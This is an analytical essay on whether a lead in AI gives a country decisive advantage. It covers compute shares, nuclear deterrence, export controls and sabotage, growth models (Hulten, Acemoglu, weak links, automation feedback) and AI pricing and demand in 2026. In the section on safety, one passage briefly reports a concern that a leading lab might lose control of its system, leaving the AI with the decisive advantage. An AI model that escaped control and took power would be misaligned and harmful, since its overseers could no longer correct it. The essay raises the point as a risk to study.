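American firms control about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10%, but Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, doubts that a lead in compute or models would automatically carry over into other areas. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies stay ahead in the most advanced AI services while China spreads slightly weaker but cheaper technology around the world and builds AI into factories, vehicles and infrastructure.

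Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including races to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations. The writer Dan Wang takes a similar view in a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute. He is sceptical about decisive strategic advantage but not about AI itself, and wants the United States to build more power plants and revive its manufacturing as well as train good models.

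Anthropic replies that advanced models will shorten research and development in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI should extend to those fields. Kahl's separate races may well describe a period when AI is useful in each field but can't yet transform any of them. Even once AI can transform them, factories will take time to build, and China starts with many more robots. It accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robot installations, according to technology executive Alvin Graylin's Asia Society paper, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

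Graylin also disputes that the United States can preserve a lead by denying China chips. By Graylin's figures, the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls. Anthropic agrees that Chinese labs have stayed close, but says they did so by getting around the controls through smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation. The trend is consistent with both views, but Anthropic's would be harder to defend if strict enforcement failed to widen the gap.

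### Turning capability into control

A lead in AI is useful only if the country that holds it can act on it in time. Anthropic expects governments to field new military capabilities within weeks of a new model. Graylin counters that the American armed forces can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work, and cites reports that they planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old version of Claude. At that speed, a two- or three-month lead would be gone before American forces could use it. Graylin thinks Chinese agencies face much shorter delays, which would mean the United States needs a longer lead than China does to get the same military benefit.

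Nuclear weapons are a more basic obstacle. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a country that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is extremely dangerous to invade, whatever the attacker's other strengths. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. To remove that protection, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence.

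Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear a superintelligent system might find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or design a missile shield that lets nothing through. Fearon answers that a first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and that the attacker could not test it realistically beforehand. The defender could respond with decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks, or move submarines into lakes. If its missiles could no longer get through, it could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities.

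Fearon accepts that the argument fails if AI can control the minds of generals and leaders, but thinks it is impossible to plan for an AI limited only by the laws of physics. That seems reasonable, though it won't persuade anyone who expects a superintelligence to find methods that people haven't thought of.

The nuclear objection works best against Bostrom's definition. A nuclear deterrent protects a country's survival, but it does much less to protect its export markets, its allies or remote territory that it cares about only moderately. Most countries have no nuclear weapons. A leader in AI could therefore gain a great deal without being able to dominate a nuclear rival, and Sytsma distinguishes economic dominance from the power to coerce.

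Rivals might also attack the leader's AI programme before it finishes. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter any rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* suggests that China might launch limited strikes or cyberattacks on data centres and chip plants rather than accept permanent subordination.

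Sytsma's simulations show why a follower might want to act early. In extreme cases where advances in AI research sped up further advances, followers that waited until the leader had five times their income prevented the 100-fold gap less than 12% of the time, even with the strongest measures Sytsma tested. Without that feedback, the same measures worked in 93% of cases. A more convincing case for a decisive advantage therefore gives rivals more reason to stop the leader by force.

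Anthropic replies that an overwhelming advantage would itself deter aggression. It might, but the dangerous period comes earlier, while the lead is growing and rivals can still act against it. The side in the lead could try to get through that period in secret, since a government can't easily pre-empt a breakthrough it doesn't know about. But secrecy is also dangerous because leaders act on what they believe about a technology, as Karl Mueller stresses in the same volume as Fearon's chapter. A government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail could still attack.

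### Protecting the lead

The argument implies a strategy of getting ahead in compute and then denying rivals both chips and models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an early case for it in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, after the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American performance at lower cost. Amodei thought DeepSeek's result made export controls more important. The aim, as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*, was to stop China from taking a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything".

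Anthropic now recommends three sets of measures. The United States should stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese access to restricted chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It should punish distillation and help American labs detect it. It should also promote American AI abroad, so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese systems. The last aim conflicts with the others, because every new customer is another possible route for copying a model. But if American labs withhold their best models, cheaper Chinese ones face less competition abroad.

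Security is probably the weakest part of the plan. Export controls can't protect a model once a thief has copied its weights, and Anthropic's paper discusses distillation much more than theft. Graylin considers software almost impossible to secure. He mentions reports that unauthorised people gained access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners because it was so good at finding security flaws.

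Supporters also defend the strategy on safety grounds. Anthropic argues that closely matched labs feel pressure to skip precautions, whereas a large lead would leave time for care and give the United States more influence in talks with China. Rendall and colleagues think that the effort to get there first would weaken safety standards. If the leader then lost control of its system, the AI would hold the decisive advantage. A lead gives time for care only if the leader is willing to slow down, which will be hard for a leader who believes that every month of progress compounds.

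However, export controls don't commit a government to a race to superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the United States can pursue its usual aim of staying ahead in technology generally without entering such a race. Even Graylin, who would limit controls to military uses and weapons of mass destruction, concedes that they could gain time in a war.

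## How savings on single tasks add up to national output

AI saves time on tasks such as drafting a contract or fixing a bug. Whether a much better model would transform an economy or only trim some of its costs depends on how those savings add up. When the savings are small, economists can estimate their combined effect using only multiplication. This method stops working when AI makes a large part of the economy's work nearly free, because output then depends mostly on the work that AI still can't do.

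### Hulten's theorem

When a task becomes cheaper to perform, total factor productivity rises by roughly the task's share of the economy multiplied by the cost saving, a rule the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose a country produces $1 trillion of goods and services a year and spends 1% of that, $10 billion, on answering customers' questions. If AI cuts that cost by 20%, the country can answer the same questions with $8 billion worth of staff and equipment and use the other $2 billion worth to produce something else. Productivity rises by 1% × 20%, or 0.2%.

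The theorem is popular because it requires little information. Economists don't need to know where the freed staff go, because in an efficient economy an hour of work is worth about the same in every use. They also don't need to know whether AI replaces the staff or helps them work faster, because only the fall in cost matters. The theorem doesn't determine who gets the $2 billion.

The rule is exact only for very small changes. When a task gets much cheaper, its share of spending changes, so a calculation based on today's shares becomes less accurate as the savings grow.

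### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a version of the theorem to estimate what AI would do for productivity over ten years. The calculation starts from published estimates that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the American economy, and that firms could profitably automate 23% of that. Together these give 4.6%. In experiments, AI tools saved workers a little under 30% of the labour cost of suitable tasks. Labour accounts for slightly more than half of all costs, so the overall saving is 14.4%. The estimate is then

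0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66% over the whole decade, which is less than 0.07% a year. The 0.71% that AI Frontiers quotes corresponds to a slightly larger saving of 15.4%.

The inputs to this calculation are easier to dispute than the multiplication itself. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology from the chatbots in the experiments. Those experiments used models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, so applying their results to a whole decade assumes that better models won't produce larger savings. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year. That is about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

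Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out several ways AI could raise output. One is by improving work that machines already do, such as detecting card fraud or controlling stock in a warehouse. Much of the growth from electricity and cheap steel came from improving factories that were already mechanised, so this could be a large omission. The estimate also excludes new products, partly because Acemoglu expects some of them to be harmful, such as more manipulative advertising. It excludes faster scientific progress because large advances seemed unlikely within ten years. Acemoglu made that judgement in 2024, when AI could do far less research than it can now.

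What remains is a reasonable estimate of how much the chatbots of 2023 would add to the existing economy if nobody improved them.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, start from the same theorem but let the inputs grow. Their working paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic. To a first approximation, their model gives

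TFP gain ≈ labour share × affected tasks × diffusion × gain per task

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, about 60% in the United States. "Affected tasks" means the fraction of workers' tasks, weighted by pay, that AI can help with or take over. Diffusion is how often people actually use AI for those tasks. The gain per task is measured as a natural logarithm, so a gain of 0.30 means output per hour is multiplied by e^0.30, or 1.35, and the task costs 26% less.

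| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share before AI | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Affected tasks | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Diffusion | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gain per task | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| **TFP gain, by multiplication** | **0.7%** | **3.2%** | **14.4%** |
| TFP gain, full model | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
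| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The extreme TFP gain is 20 times the modest one because differences in the three inputs multiply. Affected tasks differ by a factor of 2.5, diffusion by 3 and the gain per task by about 2.7. Two economists who disagree moderately about each input could therefore reach very different conclusions about the economy.

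The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's calculation. In both, AI helps with labour worth about 2.5% of national income and saves a little over a quarter of the cost of that labour. The main difference is that the modest scenario reaches this point by 2030, while Acemoglu allows a decade.

The 2030 figures are assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. The starting point has more evidence behind it, but not much. They estimate from records of how people use Claude that AI affected 14% of tasks by mid-2026. They put diffusion at 10%, after a government survey found that 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025. With a gain per task of 0.30 to 0.45, the total productivity gain so far is only 0.25–0.4%, which is why the scenarios still look alike.

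The inputs probably also rise together. A better model can do more kinds of work and saves more time on each, which gives firms more reason to adopt it. Improvements in AI could therefore raise output faster than a forecaster would expect from looking at one input at a time.

The gain per task may rise in jumps as AI improves. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, where AI can run several neighbouring steps as one unbroken chain. If an insurance claim has five steps and AI can do all but the third, a person has to take over, understand what the AI has done, do the third step and hand the claim back. Once AI can do the third step as well, the firm saves the time spent on that step and on both handovers. A small improvement in the model could then be worth more than the large improvements before it. Hulten's theorem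 still works, but only if the economist measures the saving on the whole claim.

### Why GDP rises more than productivity

In all three scenarios, GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP. The TFP figure holds the amount of capital fixed, but AI also leads firms to acquire more of it. Automation moves work from people to machines, and higher returns attract the investment needed to buy the machines.

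In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI. Capital earns a little over 40% of income, so the extra capital adds between five and six percentage points to GDP, on top of the 3.1% from TFP. Higher unemployment slightly reduces the total gain, to 8.3%. The contribution from capital depends on how readily people supply it. In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by 21% if investment responds weakly and by 43% if firms can get as much capital as they want at today's rate of return.

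In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by a third but the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and the whole increase goes to owners of capital. Wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been, while wages in other jobs are 34% higher because electricians, carers and builders have become relatively scarce.

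Korinek and colleagues also assume competitive markets, in which the price of each task equals what it costs to perform, so no developer can charge a premium for having the best AI. AI is therefore a commodity even in the scenario with 15% growth, and a country could in principle get transformative gains from AI models that earn their developers only an ordinary return.

The model's biggest omission is robotics. It applies AI only to management, professional, sales and office occupations, which employ 62.4% of American workers, and assumes no rapid progress in physical work. This is the main reason it stops at 2030. It also leaves out any feedback from AI research to AI itself, although the assumed gains per task could include some. Even in the extreme scenario, AI's effect on research in general raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues describe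 as a likely lower bound.

### Weak links

Even if AI let architects draw up perfect plans in a minute for free, they would still have to wait for roofers, so the number of new houses would hardly change. Roofing is a weak link, an essential task that limits total output however cheap other tasks become.

How much weak links limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task can raise output without limit, but if σ is below 1, every task is essential and even an infinite amount of one adds only a finite amount to output.

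Jones and Tonetti, who both teach at Stanford, work out how much it adds. The mathematics is simplest when σ is 0.5. Divide all tasks into two groups, and let X be the output of the tasks AI takes over and Z the output of the rest. Total output Y then satisfies

1/Y = a/X + b/Z

where a and b are fixed weights. In a competitive economy, the tasks in X earn a share s of national income equal to their part of the right-hand side, so a/X is s/Y and b/Z is (1 − s)/Y. If AI makes X infinite, a/X disappears. With Z unchanged, the new value of 1/Y is (1 − s) times the old one, and output has grown by a factor of

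1 / (1 − s)

Time on a building job works the same way. If a job takes four hours of paperwork and six hours on site, and the paperwork becomes instant, the crew can finish 10/6 as many jobs, or 67% more. It can never do better than that without working faster on site. For other values of σ below 1, the factor is

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Cognitive occupations employ 62.4% of workers, and labour earns 60% of all income, so cognitive work earns about 37% of all income. The results depend heavily on σ.

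| Elasticity σ | Free software (2% of income) | Free cognitive work (37% of income) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | output rises by 0.9% | output rises by 22% |
| 0.5 | output rises by 2% | output rises by 60% |
| 0.75 | output rises by 6% | output roughly quadruples |

When σ is 0.5, free software makes the economy only 2% richer, while free cognitive work makes it 60% richer. For an economy with an output of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the United States, 60% would be an extra $18 trillion a year. AI would be completely commoditised, since it would be free and nobody would earn anything from selling it, yet it would cause one of the largest economic changes in history.

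These figures hold everything else fixed, so they leave out any work the displaced office workers do next. If those workers all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same equation with σ at 0.5 would give roughly twice today's output. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the 60% is closer to a short-run effect.

Optimists and sceptics differ mainly on a few things, and one is the value of σ. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, arguing that σ can't be higher than the elasticity between labour and capital, which most studies put between 0.3 and 0.7. They also note that computers' share of national income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though the number of transistors on a chip has risen 50-million-fold since the 1970s. If σ were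 above 1, that share should have grown as computing got cheaper.

If AI follows the same pattern of a falling share, it could take up a smaller part of the economy as it improves. People who sell AI may then not get rich from it, even while its users gain enormously. The money would go to whatever stays scarce. The slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) use radiologists as the example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training them. There are now more radiologists than before, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of what they do.

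### Why the last tasks are worth the most

Weak links are also some reason to expect the final steps in AI to matter more than all the earlier ones. With σ at 0.5 and other inputs fixed, making half of all work free doubles output. Making 90% of it free multiplies output by 10, and 99% by 100. Going from 98% to 99% adds 50 times today's output, which is 50 times as much as the entire first half adds.

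But these steps have to extend AI to new kinds of work to add much to output. Software is such a small part of the economy that a model that writes perfect rather than good software adds very little through this channel, while the first model that can run a building site might add a great deal. General benchmark scores don't show which weak links a model removes.

Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring some of its risks forward, because damaging a single link can cause great harm. An AI that is superb at software but poor at everything else would add little to output, yet somebody could use it to attack the financial system.

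### How fast the weak links disappear

Jones and Tonetti use the past to estimate how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. According to their figures, machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from automating new tasks. If firms had stopped doing so in 1950 but continued to improve the machines they had, they would have lost at least 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023.

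They then simulate two futures. In both, automation makes it easier to produce new ideas, which leads to more automation.

In the first, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines can eventually do every task or only 97% of them.

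In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage over people has grown by 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that infinite income is physically impossible. The result is best read as growth accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

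One number largely determines which future the model produces. Jones and Tonetti call it Φ, and it measures how strongly automation feeds on itself:

Φ ≈ (growth in people's productivity + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth in output

Here the automation rate is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth eventually stabilises if Φ is below 1 and explodes if Φ is above 1. With σ at 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7% and output growth of 3%, Φ is about 1. With the computer industry's rate of 4%, Φ is about 2.

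The historical pattern is therefore very close to the threshold. Jones and Tonetti put the pattern's exact value at 0.95, which implies that growth would eventually reach 19% a year, though only after a very long time. In their slow scenario, gains are delayed rather than permanently modest.

Φ is so close to 1 that small errors in the data could change the conclusion, and the data are rough. To measure automation since 1950, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's figure, their estimate of machines' minimum advantage in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The results have also changed between versions. Growth in the fast scenario reaches just under 10% by 2040 in the March paper and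 13% in Jones's slides from May 2026.

### Objections to a slow acceleration

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Dominic Coey, 2026) gives several reasons to expect faster growth. One is that real companies would concentrate on bottlenecks, because the tasks that hold back output are also the most profitable to automate. In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. This is a good objection, but companies had the same incentive in the past, and the historical automation rate already includes their efforts. Coey's argument therefore requires AI to make companies better at removing bottlenecks, as well as more eager to do so.

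Coey also doubts that the model's parameters will stay the same. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work or choose better experiments, so each new idea would lead to more ideas than before. The model doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers, a kind of labour that investors can expand by paying for more of it. Jones and Tonetti's model already allows capital to replace people completely at a task, so digital workers would matter mainly if they could take over tasks faster than earlier machines did. Finally, Coey notes that people often use AI alongside their own work. If AI also makes people better at the bottleneck tasks, slow human progress is less of a constraint. Coey concedes that proposing such extensions is much easier than building them into a working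 model.

A more radical objection is that the elasticity stops mattering once machines can do everything people can. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, so they exclude most of the progress in AI systems that can learn many tasks. If general-purpose robots match an ordinary worker by about 2030, people will no longer be the weak links, and things like energy will become the next constraints. Someone who expects such robots could accept the whole model and still predict 30% growth by 2040.

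The disagreement is then mostly about physical work. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still do some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Jones also mentions self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race in 2005. This suggests that the last few percent of automation can take a long time, although a car that learned only to drive may not be a good guide to robots built on general models.

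### When machines can do all the work

Trammell and Korinek (2023) find in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that fully automating production, so that no weak links remain, would dramatically raise growth in a wide range of economic models, even if machines did no research.

The reason is that machines could then build more machines without any help from people. In today's economy, a firm that doubles its equipment but not its staff gets less than twice the output, because there is nobody to run the extra machines. If machines need no staff, twice as many machines produce twice as much, including twice as many new machines. Suppose that each dollar's worth of machines produces A dollars of output a year, that the economy reinvests a fraction i of its output, and that a fraction δ of the machines wears out. The growth rate is then

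g = iA − δ

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy reinvests 20% of output and that 5% of capital wears out each year. In their model, capital and workers together now produce about 40 cents of output a year per dollar of capital. If machinery alone produced that much, the economy would grow by 3% a year. If it produced a full dollar, growth would be 15%. If the machines kept improving, output per dollar of machinery would rise every year and growth would keep accelerating. How much growth jumps therefore depends on the machines' price as well as their abilities, and a robot that could do any job but cost $10 million would change very little.

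Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research without production would speed up a transformation but might not cause one by itself. An AI could design a better factory every week, but if people still had to build the factories, construction would limit how quickly output grew. This weakens the economic case that research alone could give a decisive advantage, at least until the research produces capable robots.

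Even nearly complete automation may not lead to explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth once AI can replace people at most or all tasks. But it also describes a model in which machines do almost everything and growth remains limited, because spending shifts towards the few tasks they can't do. Regulation could also limit growth by reserving some tasks for people.

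Full automation would also greatly reduce labour's share of income. Wages could still rise if output grew faster than that share fell. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how scarce natural resources become.

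## Whether buyers pay for the most capable model

Korinek and colleagues assume that no developer can charge extra for having the best AI, but customers sometimes do pay extra for it. Whether this makes sense depends less on the price per token than on what the customer loses when a cheaper model fails.

### The cost of a finished task

Suppose one attempt at a task costs p and succeeds with probability q. Each failure costs the customer F, perhaps in the staff time it takes to spot the mistake and undo it. A customer who tries again until the model succeeds needs 1/q attempts on average, of which (1 − q)/q fail. The expected cost of a finished task is therefore

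p/q + F × (1 − q)/q

| | $0.50 model, succeeds 60% of the time | $5 model, succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per finished task | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| Paid to the developer | $0.83 | $5.56 |
| Failures per finished task | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Total cost if a failure costs $1 | $1.50 | $5.67 |
| Total cost if a failure costs $20 | $14.17 | $7.78 |

The two models cost the same overall when each failure costs $8.50. If a failure costs less than that, the customer should buy the cheaper model, even though it fails four times as often.

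When a failure costs $20, the better model saves the customer $6.39 per task. Its developer could raise the price of an attempt from $5 to $10.75 before the customer would do better with the cheap model. But if a second developer offered the same 90% success rate, the two would have to compete on price, and the customer would keep most of the saving. The better model would still create the same value, but its developer would capture less of it.

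The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, points out that a model that misreads a task once tends to misread it again, so retrying helps a cheap model less than the formula suggests. A customer can instead try the cheap model once and pass its failures to the better one. If a failure costs $1 and the better model still succeeds on nine in ten of those tasks, a finished task costs $3.17. Semafor reported in June 2026 that some customers were saving up to 95% by sorting tasks in advance and sending only the complex ones to the best models.

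The formula also assumes that the customer notices each failure. A wrong figure in a tax return may go unnoticed until an audit, so a careful firm pays someone to check every attempt. If each check costs k, checking adds k/q to the cost of a finished task, which again favours the more reliable model.

Spending roughly follows this logic. Vercel (2026), which runs a gateway that gives software developers access to many companies' models, found that customers pay far more per token for back-office and recruiting work than for personal assistants. It attributes the difference to how expensive a wrong answer is. But in data that Demirer and colleagues collected in late 2025, customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation and only $0.17 for translation. A bad translation can surely do more damage than a badly optimised web page, so customers must also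 consider other things, such as whether a cheap model is already good enough. Of all the categories, customers used the least capable models for translation and the most capable for programming.

### Long tasks

Reliability matters more when a task has many steps. If one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing a 100-step task, while a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance. A customer who tested both models on short questions might not notice the difference, which is less than one percentage point per step.

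If a task must have a 90% chance of success, the first model can handle about 10 steps and the second about 105. For a buyer who needs 100 steps done without supervision, only the second model meets that standard. If it again costs $5 per attempt against $0.50 for the first, it is cheaper overall once each failure costs more than about $2.60.

A coding agent can run tests and fix some of its mistakes, so its success rate falls more slowly with task length than this calculation implies. But correcting more errors has a similar effect to making fewer, and the best models may be better at both. This would explain why Mowshowitz found Fable 5.2 worth its price mainly for long or difficult work.

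### The price war of 2026

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it cost roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4, according to Semafor. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. The data scientist Max Woolf notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) that without the cut, Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper models.

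The table gives list prices per million tokens, first for input and then for output.

| Model line | Summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable | Fable 5, June: $10 / $50 | Fable 5.2, November: $8 / $40 | 20% |
| Anthropic's Opus | Opus 5, July: $5 / $25 | Opus 5.5, September: $4 / $20 | 20% |
| OpenAI's Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, June: $5 / $30 | GPT-6.1 Sol, September: $2 / $10 | 60–67% |
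| OpenAI's Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna, June: $1 / $6 | GPT-6 Luna, September: $0.10 / $0.50 | 90–92% |

The price war widened the range of prices. In June, Fable cost eight to ten times as much as Luna. By November, Fable 5.2 cost 80 times as much as Luna had in September. This seems to continue an older pattern. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Flagship prices followed no clear trend, mostly because models that reason at length before answering cost so much more.

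The price of a given level of ability fell much faster than the price of the best model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September at $10 and $50. On 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf found about as good, at a fifth of the price. Woolf also rates Opus 5.5 above Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had launched three weeks earlier at two and a half times the price. Customers still paid a high price for the best model available, but each model was worth that price for only a few weeks, partly because its own developer undercut it.

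Some of the reductions also do not appear in list prices. A coding agent rereads its whole conversation at every step, and developers charge a lower "cache" rate for text the model has already processed. Anthropic kept the main prices of Fable 5.1 unchanged but cut this rate by 75%. Woolf estimates that the change made the model 70–75% cheaper to use for coding.

A lower price doesn't have to mean a lower profit. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing than Opus 5, so some of the price cut reflects lower costs, though nobody outside the company can tell how much.

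An 80-fold difference in price can also amount to little money. In PitchBook's representative task, an agent reads 60,000 tokens and writes 12,000. At the prices in the table, one attempt costs 96 cents with Fable 5.2 and just over one cent with GPT-6 Luna. If their success rates were 90% and 60%, Fable would be the better buy whenever a failure cost more than about $1.90, which is about two minutes' pay for someone who earns $60 an hour.

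But few customers who need a good model are choosing between Fable and Luna. The same attempt would cost 24 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol. If Sol succeeded 88% of the time, a failure would have to cost more than $31 for Fable to be worth its higher price. The price a developer can charge for its best model therefore depends on how much better that model is than the next-best one.

### What businesses spent

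Through 2025, businesses mostly used falling prices to buy better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a GPT-4-class model fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price customers paid per token hardly changed. Still, nine-tenths of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less on a capability index where the best model scored above 0.7.

Average prices did fall in 2026. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and tracks business spending, publishes an index of what American firms pay for AI. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the average price per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. The share of tokens from frontier models (Ramp counts Opus, Fable and Sol) fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%, though it was still higher than at the start of July. Some firms told Ramp that they had made cheaper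 models the default for all their staff because those models performed well enough.

Ramp found little sign that customers were leaving for open-weight models. Only 6.4% of the businesses that paid for AI used a service that offers such models. Most of the growth was in cheaper products from the big American labs, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore kept these customers but earned less on each token.

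Taken at face value, the figures from Tunguz imply an 11% fall in spending, which would mean a price elasticity of demand of about 0.8. Elasticity here is the percentage change in quantity for each 1% change in price, and any value below 1 means that price cuts reduce revenue.

This calculation is unreliable for two reasons. Tunguz counts the 50% growth in volume from July, but the 41% fall in price began in March. He also credits both figures to Ramp, whose September report gives no number for volume.

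The average price also falls when customers move to cheaper models, even if no seller changes a price. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that this happened on the company's gateway in July. With June's mix of models, the average price would have stayed about the same. An elasticity is supposed to measure how customers respond to a price, but here the change in the average price resulted from customers' choices.

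Over the same period, developers released better models, which would have increased demand at any price, and many engineers took August off.

Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports later figures from Ramp's platform, which show no fall in spending close to 11%. Businesses' spending on tokens jumped by 42% in July, grew by 1.5% over August and September together, and rose by another 1.65% in October. After the July jump, spending barely grew while token volume kept rising. The labs were supplying more tokens for roughly the same money, so any extra value went to their customers.

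The estimate by Demirer and colleagues, slightly above 1, has the advantage of holding capability constant. Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices, and the researchers measured how each host's sales changed when its price changed from one day to the next. The result could still reflect customers switching between hosts.

People's working hours may limit how quickly demand grows, even if prices fall, because employees apparently still start most AI work. Freedom Bunker reports that Sunday's share of the tokens businesses use on Ramp's platform fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. Sunday's share of tokens would be larger if agents worked on their own around the clock.

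### How quickly customers switch

Customers of Vercel's gateway can switch models by editing one line of code, and they often do. Of the teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026, three in four moved at least a tenth of their use to different models, and three in five moved at least a quarter. Models that had been on the gateway for less than six months handled 81% of July's tokens. Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to about a quarter.

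A quarter of the teams reduced their cost per token by more than 30%, and most of these had been paying well above the average. Another quarter, mostly teams that had been paying less than the average, paid at least 20% more. Many customers still seem to be working out how good a model each job needs.

Anthropic received 65% of customer spending on Vercel's gateway in July but handled only 30% of the tokens. Its tokens cost 4.4 times as much on average as everyone else's. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. Vercel values all use at list prices, so discounts for large customers would reduce Anthropic's real share.

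A model's share of tokens can therefore be a poor guide to its share of revenue. In August, Tunguz found that 84% of tokens on OpenRouter came from models below the state of the art. The six most popular models accounted for 80% of all tokens, offered about 77% of the best available performance and cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable 5. If a model with 5% of the tokens costs 40 times as much per token as the rest, it brings in about two-thirds of the revenue.

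Open-weight models were beginning to compete for this money too. Their share of spending on Vercel's gateway stayed below 4% from April to June, then rose to 8.6% in July. Nearly all of the increase went to new models from Moonshot and Z.ai, which cost more than 11 times DeepSeek's rate and can do some of the long agent work that customers used to buy from closed labs. OpenRouter's history suggests that such gains can reverse. Open-weight models' share of tokens there rose to 45% in August 2025 and fell to 25% by December, according to detailed data from Demirer and colleagues, although they say in their summary that it never reached 30%.

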